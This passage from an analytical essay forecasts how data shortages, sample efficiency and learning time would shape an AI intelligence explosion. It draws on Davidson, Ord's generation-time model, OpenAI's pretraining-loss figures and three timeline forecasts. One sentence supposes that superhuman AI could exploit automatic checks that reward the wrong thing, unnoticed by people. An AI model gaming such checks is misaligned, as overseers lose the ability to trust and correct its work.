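The table also assumes that the algorithm never improves. But a company can train each new algorithm on all the recordings it already has. If better algorithms halved the experience needed every six months, an AI that started by needing 1,000 times as much as a person would have enough after about 13 months. One that started by needing a million times as much would have enough after five years, instead of 4,800. The six-month halving time is only an assumption, and the five-year case needs ten halvings in a row. Still, for a very inefficient learner, the pace of research on algorithms matters far more than the pace of recording.

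Learning many fields need not take much longer than learning one. If 499 fields take four months each and one takes five years, a company that records them all at once finishes in five years, while learning them one after another would take 171 years. The company would need half a million people to record and enough chips to process the results. If chips are scarce, the fields have to share them and the processing times add up.

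Waiting for results can slow an AI more than collecting records does. Suppose, as before, that a chip factory has to run five three-month batches, each with settings that depend on the previous batch's results. That takes 15 months even if the AI can gather a career's worth of recordings in two days. If the AI gathers recordings while the batches run, the recording takes longer than the batches only when the AI needs more than about 260 times a person's experience. Below that, needing fewer recordings saves no time unless the AI also needs fewer batches.

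### Three phases and three shortages

These calculations cover fields that an AI learns after it has become good at AI research. In the Forethought analysis, Davidson places that learning in the last of three phases. First, AI companies automate AI research, mostly by scaling up current methods further. A software intelligence explosion follows, in which AI becomes much better at AI research and perhaps improves more slowly at other work. In the last phase, broad deployment, AI learns thousands of specific jobs.

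Davidson also distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A shortage of quantity means too little data of a kind the company already has, such as encyclopedia articles. A shortage of quality means the data shows the right skills but not at a high enough level. A shortage of coverage means some skills are missing from the data, such as how to operate a factory's machines.

| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
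|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Already reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs | Already reduces those gains | Little data on skills such as research taste |
| Software intelligence explosion | Not a serious problem | Hard to improve beyond the best human work | No human writing about newly invented techniques |
| Broad deployment | Small amounts are enough for an efficient learner | Messy records are good enough | Most jobs missing at first, but companies can record them |

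Davidson is confident mainly about the later phases, says little about the first phase, and accepts that data shortages could delay it significantly. If reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, a company might have to build separate training data for most parts of AI research.

That work is well under way, judging by how much researchers now value their agents. OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30%. A separate question asked how much of their team's staff they would give up, and the median answer was 40%.

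The software intelligence explosion starts at what Davidson calls AI-human parity. At that point, a company would make about as much research progress using only its AIs as using only its human researchers without any AI developed since 2020. People and AIs working together might achieve perhaps ten times as much as people alone, because they are good at different things.

Davidson doesn't expect the quantity of data to slow this phase, because better software achieves the same ability with less computation and data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. However, some improvements only show their full benefit in larger training runs. Davidson thinks progress on algorithms might be half as fast if training computation stopped growing, which could prevent the explosion. Davidson counts this as a shortage of chips, not data.

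### The paradigm tax

During the explosion, AI would invent techniques that nobody has written about. Current models have low sample efficiency, meaning they need far more examples than human researchers do to learn anything new. Davidson expects this to persist at the start of the explosion and calls the resulting handicap with new techniques a paradigm tax. AI could still match human researchers at that point by running more copies, thinking faster and knowing more.

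Today's models understand the Transformer because they learned from a huge amount of human writing and code about it. If an AI replaced the Transformer with something very different, most of that material would do little to help it find faults in the new design or improve it. New programming languages and ways of organising research would cause the same problem. An AI could therefore do worse than people on techniques it had just invented, even if it matched them on the ones it inherited.

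To teach the invention to its next model, the company would need a large and varied collection of explanations, programs and worked examples, because models trained with current methods learn little from a single paper. With enough chips, an AI could produce this collection in days, using the Stanford researchers' method of writing many texts about a few documents.

Perhaps nobody understands the new technique well yet. Davidson points out that physicists understand general relativity much better now than Einstein did in 1917. An AI that misunderstood its own invention could fill the training data with mistakes. But it would be able to run the technique and check many of its explanations by experiment, which is much harder to do with a contract.

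A company would adopt a technique only if the gain exceeded the cost of teaching it to its models. The need for teaching would still slow progress, because the company would either pay that cost or pass over a promising idea.

If the best new learning algorithm looked very unlike anything in the literature, an AI that needs many examples to learn something new would be slow to learn to work with it. But a good enough learning algorithm would remove that limit. Human researchers didn't need millions of tutorials to start using the Transformer in 2017, and an AI that learned as efficiently as they did could work from a few papers and its own experiments.

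### Data better than the best human work

AI companies have improved their training data by removing bad pages and hiring experts to demonstrate difficult work. Both methods bring the data closer to what Davidson calls the human-quality ceiling, but neither can raise the data above it. The ceiling is roughly the best data that companies can easily get from human experts or from things people have made.

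Improving further requires generating new training data. One method is to have a model spend a long time on a problem, trying several approaches and checking each, and then train it to produce the improved answer directly. The trained model starts the next round from a higher level. AlphaZero improved in much the same way.

People can often set a problem and check an answer without being able to find the answer themselves, so reinforcement learning can already produce some data that is better than human work. But having a model think longer to produce this data uses chips that the company could have used for other research. It is less clear that longer thinking gives a better answer in a field like contract law, where checking the work can be nearly as hard as doing it.

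Davidson therefore expects a one-time slowdown in AI progress as it passes the ceiling. The slowdown may be small, because companies already use data close to the ceiling in many areas, and progress in those areas may not have slowed.

Patel and Han's experiment with old and new training data gives a rough estimate of how much progress could slow if gains from data shrank. Better data accounted for about 3.6 of the 5.5 doublings in efficiency they measured. If gains from data stopped while other gains continued at the old rate, each further doubling would take 2.9 times as long. If gains from data continued at half their old rate, each would take 1.5 times as long.

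Davidson would be surprised if data shortages made the software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long, though this is a personal estimate and not the result of a model. On these figures, the estimate holds if data keeps improving at least about a quarter as fast as before. That rate seems plausible for mathematics and programming, where computers can check much of the work. However, the experiment used small models and left out reinforcement learning, and the calculation doesn't include the paradigm tax.

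### Whether progress would still accelerate

A slower explosion could still speed up over time. Davidson argues that the handicaps make every step harder by about the same proportion, so if each step would have been shorter than the last without them, it still is. The table shows when this argument holds, assuming that without any handicap the first step takes 12 months and each later step takes 20% less time than the one before.

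| Step | No handicap | Every step takes 50% longer | Handicap grows 25% per step | Every step takes 3 months longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 18 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| Second | 9.6 | 14.4 | 12 | 12.6 |
| Third | 7.7 | 11.5 | 12 | 10.7 |
| Fourth | 6.1 | 9.2 | 12 | 9.1 |

Progress still accelerates under a constant 50% handicap, but a handicap that grows by 25% at each step cancels the acceleration exactly. If every step takes a fixed three months longer than it otherwise would, progress accelerates at first, but no step can take less than three months.

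Davidson has reason to expect a constant handicap, since every new paradigm starts with no published research on it. But the handicap might grow with later paradigms. A replacement for the Transformer would still share some ideas with existing work, while a paradigm two steps after that might share very few. Once AI exceeded human ability, people would also find it harder to notice when an automatic check was rewarding the wrong thing.

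The tax could also shrink, and Davidson expects it to disappear once AI learns from a few examples as well as people do. In that case, progress would slow for a while and then accelerate again. On balance, Davidson's claim is convincing for AI research, where the company can test inventions directly, but it holds only if AI gets better at learning before the handicaps have grown much.

### The time around the loop

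The fixed three-month delay matters because of a mathematical result by Toby Ord. Economists often model self-improvement with an equation in which A is the AI's ability:

rate of improvement = k × A^r

Here k and r are constants. If r is greater than 1, ability rises past every finite level before a certain date, called a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord observes that this model treats improvement as continuous, although an AI has to finish building its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the time for one round the generation time.

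If T₁ is the time for the first round, T₂ for the second, and so on, growth becomes unlimited in finite time only if both of these are true:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... adds up to a finite total.
- The gains in ability from all the rounds don't add up to a finite total.

If the rounds take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, halving each time, an unlimited number of them fit into two years. Ability would then become unlimited in that time even if each round added the same fixed amount. But if every round takes at least a day, only a finite number fit into any period, and no gain per round, however large, can produce a singularity. Rounds can also shrink towards zero too slowly to produce one. If they take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months and so on, with each lasting 12 months divided by the round number, they add up to an unlimited time.

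Like most people who use such models, Ord doesn't expect ability to become infinite. The result matters because it changes what the models predict before they break down. Ord thinks one likely course is that growth speeds up while AI shortens the rounds, continues at a fast but steady rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and then levels off. It could level off because, for example, some skills lack training data.

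If each round of self-improvement includes learning, the time that learning takes could set a minimum length for the round. Suppose the first round takes 12 months, and 11 of those months halve with each round while one month of learning stays fixed. Only three rounds would be finished after two years, compared with an unlimited number if the learning time halved too. Later rounds would take little more than a month each.

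This still wouldn't make progress slow. If each round doubled the AI's ability, monthly rounds would multiply it by about 4,000 in a year. Ord similarly argues that a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of human-only progress into a year and could be dangerous even without a singularity.

The result therefore depends on what the AI has to learn in each round. Inside a data centre, it has to learn its latest inventions, which takes experiments and chips. Legal knowledge does little to help build the next model, so the AI doesn't have to learn contract law. If a new design has to relearn law from the start, the company can reuse the texts it saved.

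Chip manufacturing would limit the speed of self-improvement if the company needed a better process for every round. Five consecutive three-month batches would make each round last at least 15 months, and doubling ability every 15 months multiplies it by only 1.7 a year. The company could keep improving software in the meantime, so this limit matters most once software improvements become hard to find.

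### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A recent jump in one measure of AI progress may look like a sign that learning has already become more efficient. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reported the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured how well each base model predicted text from the company's codebase that the model had not been trained on. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better. A model that scored about 0.76 began solving major open problems in mathematics.

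In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 of these models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the new rate and nearly three years at the old one.

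A falling loss doesn't by itself show better sample efficiency, because loss also falls when a developer keeps the same learning algorithm but uses a larger network, more training text or better text. The graph shows loss against time, not against the amount of text each model learned from. To show that learning had become more efficient, OpenAI would have to train the old and new algorithms on the same text and compare the results.

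OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, suggests more specifically that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and spare computing power within a few months. If so, some of the new rate would be a one-off recovery. gw is not certain of this, but thinks it should be the default explanation.

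The measurement may also exaggerate the change. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Ord worries that the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI made the measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test set was small.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives figures for OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scored 137, well below o3.

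The acceleration at Anthropic is similarly hard to interpret. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, argues that OpenAI's rate of progress on that index doubled when it introduced reasoning models in 2024. Anthropic's doubled about a year later, perhaps for the same reason. If so, each company had one jump from a new kind of training. METR, however, thinks most of Anthropic's speed-up came from using AI in the company's research. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR concluded a research breakthrough or a large new supply of data might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted.

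Neither company's results show how many examples a model would need to learn contract law. But if AI is already speeding up research on pretraining, a better learning algorithm could arrive sooner. Pachocki thinks a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027.

### Three forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In it, AI programmers surpass people in March 2027 and superintelligence follows around the end of that year. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely single year, but thought there was a good chance it would take longer. The scenario's AI company pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks, while automated researchers quickly improve how efficiently AI learns. The short interval between superhuman programmers and superintelligence depends on that improvement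 happening within months.

Ramez Naam criticises the scenario's pace in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* by comparing it with data on real work inside OpenAI. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the scenario projected. This is evidence about automating AI research, but it provides little evidence about how quickly a later algorithm could learn other fields.

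Patel forecasts that AI will match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, which leaves about two years for learning the other fields. The forecast assumes that AI companies can automate AI research without much outside knowledge, and that the resulting systems will learn from far less data than today's models.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. In a 2025 essay, Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that fully automating research takes such a wide range of abilities that AI would by then have automated much of the rest of the economy. On that view, AI can't master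 research first and learn most other things later.

The worked calculation shows roughly how efficiently an AI would have to learn for each forecast to come true, if 1,000 people in each field recorded their work throughout the period.

| Forecast | Period for learning | Most experience the AI could need, compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's scenario | 9 months | About 160 times as much |
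| Patel | 2 years | About 420 times as much |
| Erdil | 13 years, from now to 2040 | About 2,700 times as much |

The periods are not strictly comparable, because Erdil's includes the time needed to automate AI research, and companies could start recording before the other two periods begin. Even so, the required efficiencies differ by a factor of only about 17, while estimates of how inefficient current systems are differ by much more.

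The time needed to record people at work would not explain a date as late as 2040 for full automation unless AI remained very inefficient at learning. If a company began recording 1,000 lawyers now and its algorithm never improved, an AI that needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person would have enough by late 2031. Full automation could take longer because physical work requires robots as well as knowledge, and because some companies may refuse to share their records for years.
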